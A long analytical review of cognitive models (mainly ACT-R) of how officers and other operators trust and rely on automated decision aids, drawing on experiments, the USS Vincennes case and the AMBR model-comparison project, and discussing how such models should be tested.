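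Practice scores give a rough idea of the true rate. Cadets were right on 77% of the practice pictures and civilians on 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, correct advice contradicted cadets about 59 times, and they accepted it about half the time. It contradicted civilians about 382 times, and they accepted it about a fifth of the time. These estimates could be well off, because they assume an even split between right and wrong advice and because people had more time in practice. Still, they suggest that cadets may be less averse to good advice than civilians, despite the nearly identical rates of 44% and 45%.

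Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of an AI from confidence in one's first answer. A modeller would therefore do better to match how often cadets switch answers when the advice contradicts their first one than to adjust a simulated cadet until it rejects 44% of right advice. The switching rate should be calculated separately for right and wrong advice.

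The cadets also switched more often when the source was well tested (8.5% of trials, across AI and human sources) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). The civilians' rates were nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%, though the testing label had a significant effect in the much larger public sample from which the 702 civilians came. The ratio between the cadets' two rates is safer to use than the rates themselves, because the paper's summary table gives their overall switching rate as 14%, about twice the figure in the text. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

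### What remembered cases leave out

The memory model that Blaha and colleagues tested on drone imagery would not predict the effect of the label. It learns from outcomes, and the West Point paper describes feedback only in the practice round, before anyone had received advice. The model would therefore make the same predictions for a well-tested aid and an unfinished one, and for cadets and civilians.

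A modeller could add the label as a cue, like the age of the data in the drone task, and give the simulated cadet some memories of tested and untested equipment. Such memories can easily have too much influence. Suppose the cadet has one memory of a tested aid being right and one, equally active, of an untested aid being wrong. With the default settings, the cadet would expect the tested aid to be right 94% of the time and the untested one 6%. The modeller could make these expectations less extreme by adding memories of both kinds of aid being right and wrong, but could then produce almost any result by choosing the mixture.

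The sensemaking model is a better starting point, because it stores written instructions as chunks and uses them to revise its estimates. Suppose a simulated cadet assumes that tested aids are right 80% of the time and untested ones 60%, and is 70% sure of a first answer. If a tested aid disagrees, the cadet's confidence should fall to 37%, and the cadet switches. If an untested aid disagrees, it should fall only to 61%, and the cadet keeps the answer. A simulated civilian might assume the same reliability for tested and untested aids. The modeller could base these assumptions on interviews about what cadets learn about testing, and would have to set them before looking at the switching rates.

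The model also needs to simulate looking at the aircraft. The cadet's 70% should come from how many features the visual module found in the time available, so that a simulated cadet who saw the tail and both wing tips resists wrong advice better than one who saw only the tail. Without this step, the model could not explain why people resist some wrong advice and accept the rest.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the lower rate of automation bias, but accept that they have not shown this. Other explanations are plausible. The cadets were better at the task, and they had volunteered from a course that offered a small amount of extra credit. They also took the survey in 2025, after ChatGPT became public in late 2022. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about AI. That is true of the first answer,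 but less obviously true of the decision to accept an AI's correction. A survey of American civilian students in 2025 would have removed two of the differences.

The experiment used cadets rather than officers, and none of them was responsible for a ship or a missile battery. The design also protected participants from automation bias by asking for their own answer first, whereas officers often see a system's label before they have formed a view. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to act when the aid gave no advice.

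### Cued searches after a night without sleep

Trained personnel searching for threats on the seabed accepted wrong cues more often than the cadets accepted wrong advice. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel formally trained in this work. The personnel scrolled through sonar images, marked objects that matched a target type and rated their confidence. Software drew dashed circles around likely targets, and the personnel had to accept or reject each circle. The software's error rates are secret, but the researchers kept them constant and based them on those of systems in use.

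Each person did four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. One session, in the morning or evening of the first day, had no cues. The table gives the results for the three sessions with cues.

| | First day | About half past midnight | 7 a.m. the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Right cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
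| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

The operators' use of the cues did not clearly change with fatigue, and they found about as many targets in less time. But they trusted the software less and became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same. The change in confidence matters because commanders use the confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralise an object.

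Standard ACT-R has no mechanism for fatigue. A modeller might represent it by making memories harder to retrieve or by letting rules fail to fire. To match these results, however, the simulated operator would have to keep searching well while losing some of its ability to tell good decisions from bad ones. Its trust would also have to fall without changing its reliance. ACT-R can produce this difference between trust and reliance if stored memories supply the answer to a trust questionnaire while learned utilities determine whether the operator presses the accept or reject key.

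Fatigue may not have caused the fall in trust. Smith and colleagues favour that explanation, partly because the operators' ratings of their familiarity with the system did not change. But the sessions in which operators were tired were also the later ones. An instance-based model could predict the same decline in rested operators if they started with a good opinion of the system and gradually accumulated memories of its errors. Repeating the experiment with a night's sleep between sessions would distinguish between the two explanations.

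The study also cannot show that the cues protected people against fatigue, because nobody searched without them when tired. On the first day, the operators found 79% of the main targets with or without cues. A single figure for all the targets does not show whether the operators missed more of those the software had failed to circle. Like the West Point experiment, the study therefore gives a modeller no data on one of the four errors, although an officer who relies on a good aid may be especially prone to it.

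### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its answer, but the official record contradicts this account. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that the data from Aegis's sensors were accurate, but that the system "was never advertised as being capable" of identifying types of aircraft. The crew acted on a false reading of the plane's altitude when they had a correct one, but they did not overrule an identification of the plane as civilian.

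The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. An operator detected a military identification signal and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the US Navy, says that the signal most likely came from an F-14 on the ground. A sailor checked the published schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark and the flight was 27 minutes late. When the aircraft was 12 to 15 miles away, a crew member reported that it was descending, although it was climbing. Twenty to thirty seconds later, the captain decided to fire.

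ACT-R suggests one way this could have happened. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and another US ship had warned off an Iranian F-14 the day before. Memories of fighters would have been recent and frequent, so a crew member could have recalled them even though a climbing aircraft fitted them poorly. A crew member who expected an attack might then have reported what an attacking fighter would do instead of what the display showed. Nobody has tested this explanation with a model, and the investigators could not account for the false report.

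The software may also have contributed. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines whether the crew confused two track numbers, which the computer assigns to aircraft. In Cox's account, the airliner began as track 4474. The computer then changed its number to 4131, which another ship had been using for it, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Training people to resist bias would not have prevented this mistake, and a simulated crew would reproduce it only if the modeller had built the renumbering into the display.

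The other ship was the frigate USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's radar signals, and judged that it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. The most damaging misplaced trust in Aegis may therefore have been Carlson's, although his ship did not have the system.

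Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the ship's large display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that the captain and his assistants would not have to look back and forth between screens. An ACT-R model could estimate how many seconds this would save and how often a simulated captain would notice the climb. But Crowe doubted that the altitude had determined the captain's decision, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack. Modellers could examine this by running the scenario with and without the false report, though the result would depend on the penalty they assigned to each kind of error.

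## Testing the model against people

The modeller sets the penalties for error and could choose ones that reproduce the decision of the Vincennes's captain, so matching that decision would be weak evidence for the model. Anyone who has to act on such a model needs to know what else it predicted correctly and how easily those predictions could have been wrong.

The easiest test for a model to pass is matching people's averages after its settings have been adjusted to fit them. Matching every condition with settings fixed beforehand is harder, and matching what each person does on each trial is harder still. The hardest test is to predict what people will do in a new condition before anyone has collected the data.

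### Shape and level

Modellers usually use two numbers to describe how closely a model's results match people's. R² is the square of the correlation between the two sets of results. It equals 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion, even if one is far above the other. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far apart they are, and is the square root of the average squared difference across conditions.

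In this invented example, officers accept more wrong advice as the pace of work rises, and two models try to predict how much.

| Pace | Officers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Fast | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Very fast | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| R² | | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| RMSE | | 20 points | 7 points |

Model A's predictions have exactly the right shape but are 20 points too high throughout. A designer could use them to judge whether a slower pace would help, but a commander who wants to know how many false alerts will get through should prefer Model B. Some researchers calculate R² in a different way that also penalises a wrong level. Model A would then score −2.2, so it helps to check which version a paper uses.

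Language models that exaggerate the effects found in psychology experiments have a similar problem.

### Four architectures, one task

In the AMBR project (Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation), the US Air Force had four teams model the same task. Gluck, Pew and Young describe the procedure in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (2005). BBN Technologies designed the experiments, collected data from people and acted as moderator. The teams learned about the task at a workshop, built their models, and then met with a panel of experts to compare the results. One team used ACT-R and another used EPIC-Soar, which joins EPIC's simulated eyes and hands to Soar's reasoning. The other two used COGNET/iGEN and D-COG.

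The task was the simplified air traffic job that Lebiere modelled. A controller accepts aircraft into a central sector, welcomes them, answers their requests to speed up and hands them over to a neighbouring controller as they leave. The aircraft cannot collide, but one that reaches a boundary without the right messages turns red and stops. The controller then gets 50 penalty points, plus 10 for each minute the aircraft stays there. The easier display colour-codes the aircraft, and the harder one relies largely on scrolling text. Each display ran at three speeds, and the faster speeds fitted the same amount of work into less time.

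*Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints* (Rosbe, Chong and Kieras, 2001) reports the penalty points of eight people in each condition and of the authors' EPIC-Soar model, run between two and nine times per condition.

| Display and speed | People's average | EPIC-Soar's average |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, slow | 1 | 0 |
| Colour, medium | 5 | 0 |
| Colour, fast | 4 | 0 |
| Text, slow | 20 | 49 |
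| Text, medium | 107 | 129 |
| Text, fast | 319 | 497 |

For these six averages, R² is 0.99 and the RMSE is 74 points. People averaged 76 points across the six conditions, so the typical error was about as large as the average score. A designer could use the model to predict that colour helps and that the text display gets much worse under time pressure, but not to predict how many aircraft would be stopped.

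Lebiere reports that ACT-R matched people's results well, both in total points and across eight kinds of error, although its scores for the fast text display were also slightly high. Marshall and Bartels (2005) report in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload* that all four models reproduced the main pattern in people's workload ratings, which were higher with text and at faster speeds.

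The workload results are weaker evidence than the error results because the modellers had to invent a way for their models to report workload. In EPIC-Soar, each job the simulated controller notices adds a workload value, from 1 for welcoming an aircraft to 10 for dealing with a red one. Rosbe and colleagues call these values "a fabrication". They expected runs with more penalty points to produce higher workload scores, as people's did, but sometimes found the opposite. They were unsure whether this was a fault, but leaned towards treating it as realistic because people's ratings do not always follow their performance either. But if both a positive and a negative relationship between penalty points and workload scores count as realistic, that relationship cannot test the model.

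The organisers gave the teams people's results for one set of scenarios and withheld those for a second set until the final comparison. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four models approximated the trends and averages. Neither that paper nor Lebiere specifies which set its results come from, and the EPIC-Soar scores above are for the first set, which the teams had already seen. The second set made similar demands on the controller, so it tested whether the models could handle new traffic rather than a new kind of situation.

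### What a good fit can prove

The four teams represented multitasking in different ways, and all of them matched the broad pattern, so the match could not show which account, if any, was right. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue more generally that a reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of those results was likely in the first place. A good fit alone does not show these things.

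The AMBR scores show why the last two matter. The eight people who used the fast text display scored from 106 to 674 points. A 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 150 to 490, so the data could not rule out a model that averaged 200 or one that averaged 450. People were also never likely to make fewer errors when they had to read messages in a hurry, and almost any model in which reading takes time would have produced the right pattern.

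Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that Kepler's work exemplified good practice, because it was easy to see what observations would have contradicted him. An ellipse fits only some paths across the sky. Researchers simulating an officer can likewise ask what behaviour by real officers would prove their model wrong.

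Modellers can argue that a cognitive architecture limits what their models can fit, because it imposes the same theory of memory and action on every task, and often the same settings. Lebiere left all of ACT-R's own settings at the values used in previous models and estimated only two numbers from the data. The National Research Council noted in 1998 that most early ACT-R modellers had instead chosen their settings to match the data they wanted to explain, while later ones could start from stable estimates. It added that modellers did not assume the default values would work for every new task, which leaves them free to abandon defaults that fail.

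Models can also be tested on timing. Byrne (2005), in *Cognitive Architectures in HCI*, points out that most architectures produce a list of actions with the time of each, so a model can predict that one task takes 2.2 seconds longer than another instead of merely longer. A model that makes the right choices at the wrong speed therefore fails the test. Timing constrained Lebiere's model less than it usually constrains ACT-R models. For software compatibility, he did not use ACT-R's simulated eyes and hands, which would have supplied their own times. His two estimates were 1 second for a mouse action and half a second for a basic look at the screen. These estimates matter a great deal in a task that penalises lateness.

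The claim that the same architecture works across many tasks is the weakest part of the answer. The equations carry over from task to task, but the production rules mostly do not. Taatgen, an architecture researcher, objects that modellers typically start from an "empty" architecture and write rules specific to each task, which means "a lack of consistency and constraint". Military models can hardly avoid this because, as the National Research Council put it, tailoring a model to a particular case substitutes for the person's history of training and knowledge.

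Lebiere defends his model by saying that he wrote the simplest one that suited the architecture, with 36 rules, rather than adjusting it to fit what people did. He argues that a match obtained this way is more likely to hold in new circumstances. The argument is sound, but unless the rules were recorded before the data were collected, readers have only the modeller's word that they weren't adjusted to fit.

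The architects' answer therefore holds for the parts of a model that the architecture fixes, but much less for the parts the modeller writes. In the line-following study, standard ACT-R had an R² of 0.46 for people's use of the automatic mode, which shows that the architecture cannot fit everything without help. The modellers raised this to 0.95 with their two additions, but that is more evidence about what skilled modellers can do once they know the result than about the architecture.

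### One person at a time

Averages can also hide differences between individuals. Suppose half of a group of officers accept every recommendation and the other half reject every one. A model in which each officer has a 50% chance of accepting each recommendation would match the group's average acceptance rate but would be wrong about every officer.

Comparing a model with one person is difficult in a task like air traffic control, because if the person lets an aircraft stop and the model does not, they soon face different screens. Marshall and Bartels used model tracing to avoid this. They adapted Lebiere's model to follow each person's recorded actions as closely as possible, then compared its workload with that person's NASA-TLX ratings. Their 16 participants had a lot of video game experience, and the comparison used only the text display.

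| Speed | Model's average workload | People's average rating | Correlation between model and ratings across the 16 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.51 | 2.7 | −0.13 |
| Medium | 0.55 | 3.8 | −0.34 |
| Fast | 0.59 | 4.9 | −0.39 |

The averages rise together almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. Within each speed, however, people for whom the model estimated a higher workload tended, if anything, to give lower ratings. With only 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so these figures don't show that the model ranks people in reverse. But a close match between three averages is little evidence of how well the model predicts individual ratings.

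Marshall and Bartels did better with a much simpler measure, the number of events waiting for the person's response at each moment. Together with each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, this count explained 88% of the variation in ratings. Adding the ACT-R measures raised that only to 89%, which was not a significant improvement. The comparison slightly favours the count, because it comes from watching the person do the task, whereas a designer wants a prediction beforehand. A freely running model could also predict the count, and that may be more useful than its workload score.

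Marshall and Bartels suggest that people rate how well their effort keeps up with the task rather than the effort itself. They divided the number of waiting events by the model's workload, and the result correlated with ratings at 0.41 to 0.55. This adds little support for their suggestion, because the number of waiting events alone correlated at 0.38 to 0.47, and the model's workload varied too little for dividing by it to make much difference.

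The questionnaire may partly explain why the model did not track individuals' ratings. A measure based on pupil size did not track them either, and Wang and Pinto note that different measures of workload frequently disagree. But a supervisor cannot use a model that has matched only the group to identify which of several officers is overloaded.

Eye movements offer another way to check a model against individuals. The original AMBR experiment didn't record them, which the expert panel criticised, but Marshall and Bartels did. People spent 72% of their time looking at the radar screen with the colour display and 58% with the text display. As the displays got faster, people looked at the messages more with text and less with colour. A model could match people's penalty points without matching where they looked, and it would then be a poor guide to where a designer should put a warning.

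### Predicting a new condition

A setting is no longer free once earlier data have fixed it. In the earlier example, an officer learns to check advice when a right answer earns a reward of 10. If the noise is 0.5, ACT-R's equations predict that the officer will eventually check about 67% of the time. But a modeller who had already watched officers check 67% of the time could have chosen the reward of 10 to match that figure, in which case the match would not be evidence for the model.

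Suppose a new screen makes the check take 3 seconds instead of 1.5. With the same reward and noise, the model predicts that checking will fall to about 20%. If officers still check half the time, the model is wrong, and the modeller can make it fit only by changing a parameter value it already uses. This is the kind of evidence Roberts and Pashler ask for, and collecting it requires only a second version of the screen.

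AMBR's second experiment included a test of this sort. In *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, Gluck and Pew describe how 90 people learned to accept or reject requests from aircraft to change altitude, based on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence. The right answer depended on one feature for some people, on one feature with exceptions for others, and on no rule for the rest, who had to learn each case. In each ten-minute scenario, people answered 16 requests and also handed over 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to other controllers. The combinations made nine conditions, with ten people in each.

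The modellers received people's learning results while they were still building their models, so Gluck and Pew expected a fairly good fit. A transfer test then measured how well the models' predictions generalised, and the modellers had no human data for this test in advance. The transfer scores matter more to a prospective user than any of the learning curves. Gluck and Pew's summary explains how to test a model properly but leaves out the scores, so it doesn't show how well the four architectures did.

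Two models of other tasks have been tested in comparable ways. The sensemaking model predicted certainty scores almost as well on new maps with new people as on the original ones. For the trust model of the cooperation games, the correlation was equivalent to an R² of 0.44, compared with 0.95 for line-following, but the modellers could not have adjusted the model to fit the results because its predictions were published before the experiment.

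### Who did the task

A model can pass all of these tests with one group of people and still be wrong about another. In the first AMBR experiment, workload ratings on the colour display rose with speed. They did not rise among Marshall and Bartels's video game players, so a model that matched the first group's ratings would have been wrong about the second's. The players found the colour display so easy that two of them fell asleep. Standard ACT-R does not model boredom, so it would have kept responding to aircraft. Officers on a quiet watch with a very good decision aid may behave more like the players than like the model.

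Serving personnel have supplied useful data on sonar cues and cockpit automation, but none of the ACT-R models of trust in the earlier sections has a reported test on serving officers. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 and 2026, battle managers worked with AI. They are much more suitable participants because they direct aircraft during combat, and so make the kind of decision these models are supposed to predict.

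Testing a model would require more detailed records than the overall results of such an experiment. If teams with AI decide faster or produce more options, the officers may be checking the AI's work efficiently or accepting it without looking, and a model of either behaviour could match those results.

| Record needed | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Each recommendation, whether it was right, and what the officer did with it | Whether the model accepts and rejects the same advice as the officer |
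| The officer's own answer on some cases, before seeing the AI's | Whether the officer relied on the AI or simply agreed with it |
| The times at which advice appeared, the officer opened the evidence and the officer decided | Whether the model takes the same steps at the same speed |
| When, if ever, the officer learned the outcome | Whether trust changes when the model says it should |
| Trust and workload ratings at several points | Whether the model's expectations and busy periods match what officers report |
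| The order of the cases and any change to the software | Whether experience with one version carries over to the next |

Ordinary computer logs could supply most of this, but not the officer's own answers and ratings. Collecting those would interrupt the work, so the experimenters would have to plan for it. They could also withhold some officers' records from the modellers until the predictions had been submitted, as AMBR's organisers did with some of their scenarios.

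### Signs of a failing model

None of the following is fatal alone, but each is a reason to trust a model less.

- A trivial rule does about as well, as a constant guess did for people's ratings of the aid in the drone imagery task.
- The simulated people are too alike. On AMBR's slow text display, three of the eight people made no errors and two scored 60 or more, while all three runs of EPIC-Soar scored between 46 and 50.
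- The model makes mistakes that people don't. On the fast text display, one EPIC-Soar run reached 1,050 penalty points, and the worst person scored 674.
- The settings change from one condition to the next. If a simulated officer needs one rate of forgetting for quiet watches and another for busy ones, the modeller has described the difference without explaining it.
- The modellers added a mechanism after seeing where the model failed, and tested the new version on the same people.
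- The hard cases are missing, as they were from the Air Force model of people directing unmanned vehicles.
- The totals are right but the steps are wrong. A simulated officer who accepts the right share of alerts without ever looking at the radar track will give bad advice about where to put the track.
- Nobody can say what result would have counted against the model.

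## What a tested model adds to experiments

A model that has passed some of these tests can simulate conditions that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to try on officers. Designers can use it to compare versions of an aid before building them. It can also run alongside an officer at work and estimate what the officer has noticed or will do next. Researchers have tried all three uses, but mostly with models that have been given only the easier tests, so the results are predictions that still need checking.

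### When an aid fails early

The instance-based model of trust came close to the ratings that 16 people gave in COBALT, the drone imagery task, where the aid was right on 70% of searches. In 2021 Lebiere and colleagues used the model to explore how an enemy could damage trust in the aid by sabotaging a limited number of searches.

In one simulation, 10% of the arrows that should have been right pointed to the wrong place, at random points in a block of 143 searches. This cut the aid's reliability to about 63%. In another, 30% of such arrows failed in the first third of the block and none failed after that. The aid was right about half the time in the first third and 70% of the time afterwards, which again averages about 63%. In other simulations, the researchers moved the failures to the middle third, gave the aid extra successes instead of failures, or added errors to the help from the commander,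 which was slower but had always been right.

The table shows how often the simulated people chose the commander.

| What changed | Age of data shown | Number of sensors shown | Both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Extra failures by the aid, at random | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra failures by the aid, first third | 49% | 49% | 34% |
| Extra successes by the aid, first third | 16% | 22% | 13% |
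| Failures by the commander, first third | 10% | 15% | 10% |

Random failures shifted 8 to 12 percentage points of choices to the commander, and concentrating the failures in the first third shifted another 7 to 9. Concentrating them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out, so the additional shift came from early failures rather than from many failures in a row.

The model's memory equations explain why. As an invented example, suppose searches are evenly spaced, each leaves a separate memory, and noise and clues have no effect. If the aid fails after three successes, the person expects it to be right on the next search with a probability of about 42%, compared with 60% if it fails after 40 successes. Using the aid in COBALT saves time only if the probability that it is right is above about 58%. The person who had seen three successes would therefore ask the commander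 next and see no new successes to outweigh the failure, while the person who had seen 40 would keep using the aid.

If officers behave like this, a unit that receives an aid before its faults are fixed may keep avoiding it after an update fixes them. The simulation suggests that countering this by starting trainees on easy cases, where the aid always works, would backfire. After extra early successes, the simulated people asked the commander less often, and most of the drop came on searches where the aid was about to fail. A better introduction would include failures at about the rate officers will meet in service, along with the clues that usually precede them.

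How much people use an aid also depends on how good the alternative is. When the commander failed early, the simulated people chose the aid on 85% to 90% of searches, although the aid had not changed. They also rated it lower, because they used it in cases where it tends to fail. An officer who trains beside a careless human expert might likewise come to depend on an aid without rating it highly.

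The published figures for these simulations are averages over the whole block, so they do not show how long the caution lasted after the early failures stopped. The researchers also did not test concentrating the failures in the last third. Their text says that early failures significantly lowered the simulated people's trust ratings of the aid, but their table puts those ratings at 81% to 83%, slightly above the 77% to 81% without sabotage. If the table is right, a questionnaire at the end of a trial would miss the damage, and a unit testing a new aid should record what officers do with it as well as what they say about it.

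### What people do after early and late errors

No one appears to have run the same comparison on people since, but several experiments have varied when an AI fails. The closest support comes from *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), in which 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. An early error significantly reduced how much people relied on the advice, but a late one did not. Trust ratings fell after both. Reliance later recovered, and trust recovered rapidly, which suggests that an early failure may do less lasting harm than the simulation implies.

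In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 online participants to play military operators or social media moderators. Each participant saw an AI classify 14 images, with at most one false alarm, and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 2.72 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military version, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error.

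The memory model can partly account for this, since it gives a failure the most weight just after it happens. But it would exaggerate the effect of timing. With the same simplifications as before, it would put the AI's expected reliability at 55% after an error on the final image and 99% after an error on the first. People's average trust in those two cases was 3.01 and 3.11. The model also treats harmless and deadly errors alike, so it cannot explain why only the deadly one lowered trust much. And because participants never chose whether to use the AI, the experiment provides little evidence about reliance. Kahr and colleagues found that early errors matter more for reliance.

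Officers will use an aid for months, so an experiment that lasted several days is especially relevant. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021), 201 people searched for housing in three sessions over a week. They could consult an AI adviser, which was either right throughout a session or wrong throughout it. Among people who had only one good session, average trust was higher if that session came first than if it came last. This may be partly because a good first session can raise all three of the ratings being averaged, while a good last session can raise only one. Among people who had two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. Those whose bad session came first trusted the adviser more after each later session.

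Explaining an early failure may not help trust recover faster. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Seeing confidence scores, reading an explanation of what the system could do or giving feedback made no difference.

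Together these results make the prediction about early failures plausible for reliance, at least in the short run. They give less reason to think that failures in the first week would keep officers from relying on an aid that then worked well for months.

### Training with more information than the job provides

An officer may train on a display that shows how old an aid's data are and how many sensors they came from, then lose some of that information in the field because of jamming or a simpler screen. A designer would like to know whether the fuller display in training helps officers or creates a habit that later misleads them. Lebiere and colleagues simulated this by giving the model one block of searches with both clues and another with only one.

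Negative predictive power is the share of requests to the commander that came when the aid would have failed. It rose well above the level for simulated people who had never seen the fuller display. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| | Age only, no earlier training | Age only, after training with both clues | Number only, no earlier training | Number only, after training with both clues |
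|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid chosen | 72% | 85% | 67% | 82% |
| Negative predictive power | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Failures avoided, out of 30 in 100 searches | 13 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Needless requests to the commander in 100 searches | 15 | 5 | 17 | 5 |

Lebiere and colleagues describe this as a benefit of training with a more transparent system. The simulated people did make better choices overall, but nearly all of the improvement came from bothering the commander less, and they avoided slightly fewer of the aid's failures than before. That would be a good trade if the commander's time is scarce and a wrong arrow wastes a few seconds, but not if a wrong label could lead a ship to fire on an airliner.

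The simulation also mixes the effect of fuller information with the effect of practice, because the people who trained with both clues had done 143 more searches than those they were compared with. It has no comparison group that spends the same extra time with one clue. Practice seems to matter a good deal, because simulated people who started with one clue and then did three blocks with both reached a negative predictive power of about 0.93, compared with 0.81 for people who did a single block with both.

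Simulated people who moved from one clue to two did worse at first. On searches where the aid was going to fail, they chose it almost 60% of the time, compared with about half the time in the baseline. Their memories from the old display outnumbered those from the new one, and the old memories faded only as new ones accumulated. Officers who receive a more informative display may therefore need some practice with it before they benefit.

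No one appears to have tested these predictions on new participants either. The experiment would need only three groups: one trained with both clues, one trained for just as long with one clue, and one untrained. All three would then work with one clue.

*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) cites an experiment in which people kept relying too much on an AI even though an indicator of its reliability stayed in view. The paper proposes showing such cues only when they are likely to change what the person does. This requires a model of that person's reliance that is trained on their history of work with the AI and runs while they are working.

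### A model that follows a pilot

A pilot who hears an alarm and does nothing may have missed it, misunderstood it or decided that it could wait. In *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020) tried to detect missed alarms by combining an ACT-R model with recordings of brain activity. Their 24 participants were mostly military pilots, with an average of 3,230 flying hours. They flew a simulated business jet alone while dealing with instructions from air traffic control, a failed fuel pump and finally an engine fire.

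The ACT-R model simulated a pilot who notices everything. When an alert sounded, the simulated pilot heard it, looked at the warning display, read the message and recalled the first step of the right checklist. The model then used its simulated sense of time to count 25 seconds and checked whether the real pilot had taken that step. It predicted that the pilots would respond correctly to every alert, and about 72% of these predictions were right.

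To add the brain recordings, the researchers first had each pilot wear a cap with 32 electrodes and count occasional high tones among many low ones. Software learned to distinguish the brain's responses to the tones that mattered from its responses to the others, with an average accuracy of 86%. During the flight, the same software used less than a second of brain activity to estimate whether the pilot had treated each alert as important. The researchers excluded three pilots, partly because of technical problems with the recordings. For the other 21, the combined model's accuracy was 87%.

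This improvement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the brain recordings could only raise the score. They affected it only when a pilot didn't respond correctly, and the combined model then scored a success if the recording suggested that the pilot had treated the alert as unimportant. The paper gives two conflicting counts, but the one that fits the 72% is 58 unexplained responses out of 210. The combined model explained 30 of those 58, and tossing a coin for each would have explained about 29.

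The recordings may still be better than chance. Marking half of the alerts that pilots did not respond to correctly as unimportant would be informative if the recordings rarely did the same for alerts that pilots responded to correctly, but Klaproth and colleagues do not report how often this second kind of marking happened. They also did the analysis after the flights, so the model did not help any pilot, although they say the method could run live without much change.

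Even a perfect version would be of limited use. The cockpit computer can already detect that a pilot has not responded after 25 seconds. Brain recordings might reveal a missed alert within a second, which matters in an engine fire but much less when an analyst has an afternoon to read a report. The software may also need retraining before each flight, because brain signals change from day to day. Richardson, Kintz and colleagues (2025), in *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness*, aim for models that would work for any operator.

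### Noticing when trust falls

A model can also track a person using only their mouse clicks. *Wires Crossed in A Digital World* (Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, funded by the US Air Force, that recommends news articles to help an analyst answer an intelligence question. As the analyst works, an instance-based model from Carnegie Mellon University predicts what they will do with each article. It might give a 50% chance of accepting the article, 20% of rejecting it and 30% of ignoring it.

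When the prediction is wrong, the system prompts the analyst to choose a reason, such as an untrustworthy source or an old date. The model then uses the answer to adjust how much weight it gives each factor for that analyst. The developers intend the prompt to repair trust before the analyst gives up on the system. It appears only after a wrong prediction, so that the analyst does not learn to ignore it.

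The developers first tried to find out which actions reveal trust. They logged 33 kinds of behaviour while six people playing the role of analysts used two versions of the system, one that recommended relevant articles and one that recommended mostly irrelevant ones. Trust ratings were generally higher when the recommendations were better, but people took about the same time to accept or reject an article with both versions, averaging 17 to 19 seconds.

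Unopened articles were harder to interpret. People who trusted the system sometimes accepted an article without opening it, while people who distrusted it sometimes rejected one unopened because they no longer thought that looking was worth the effort. Software that counted only unopened articles would confuse the two. Also recording whether the person accepted or rejected the article would separate these cases, but an analyst might also reject an article unread because its title shows that it is off topic.

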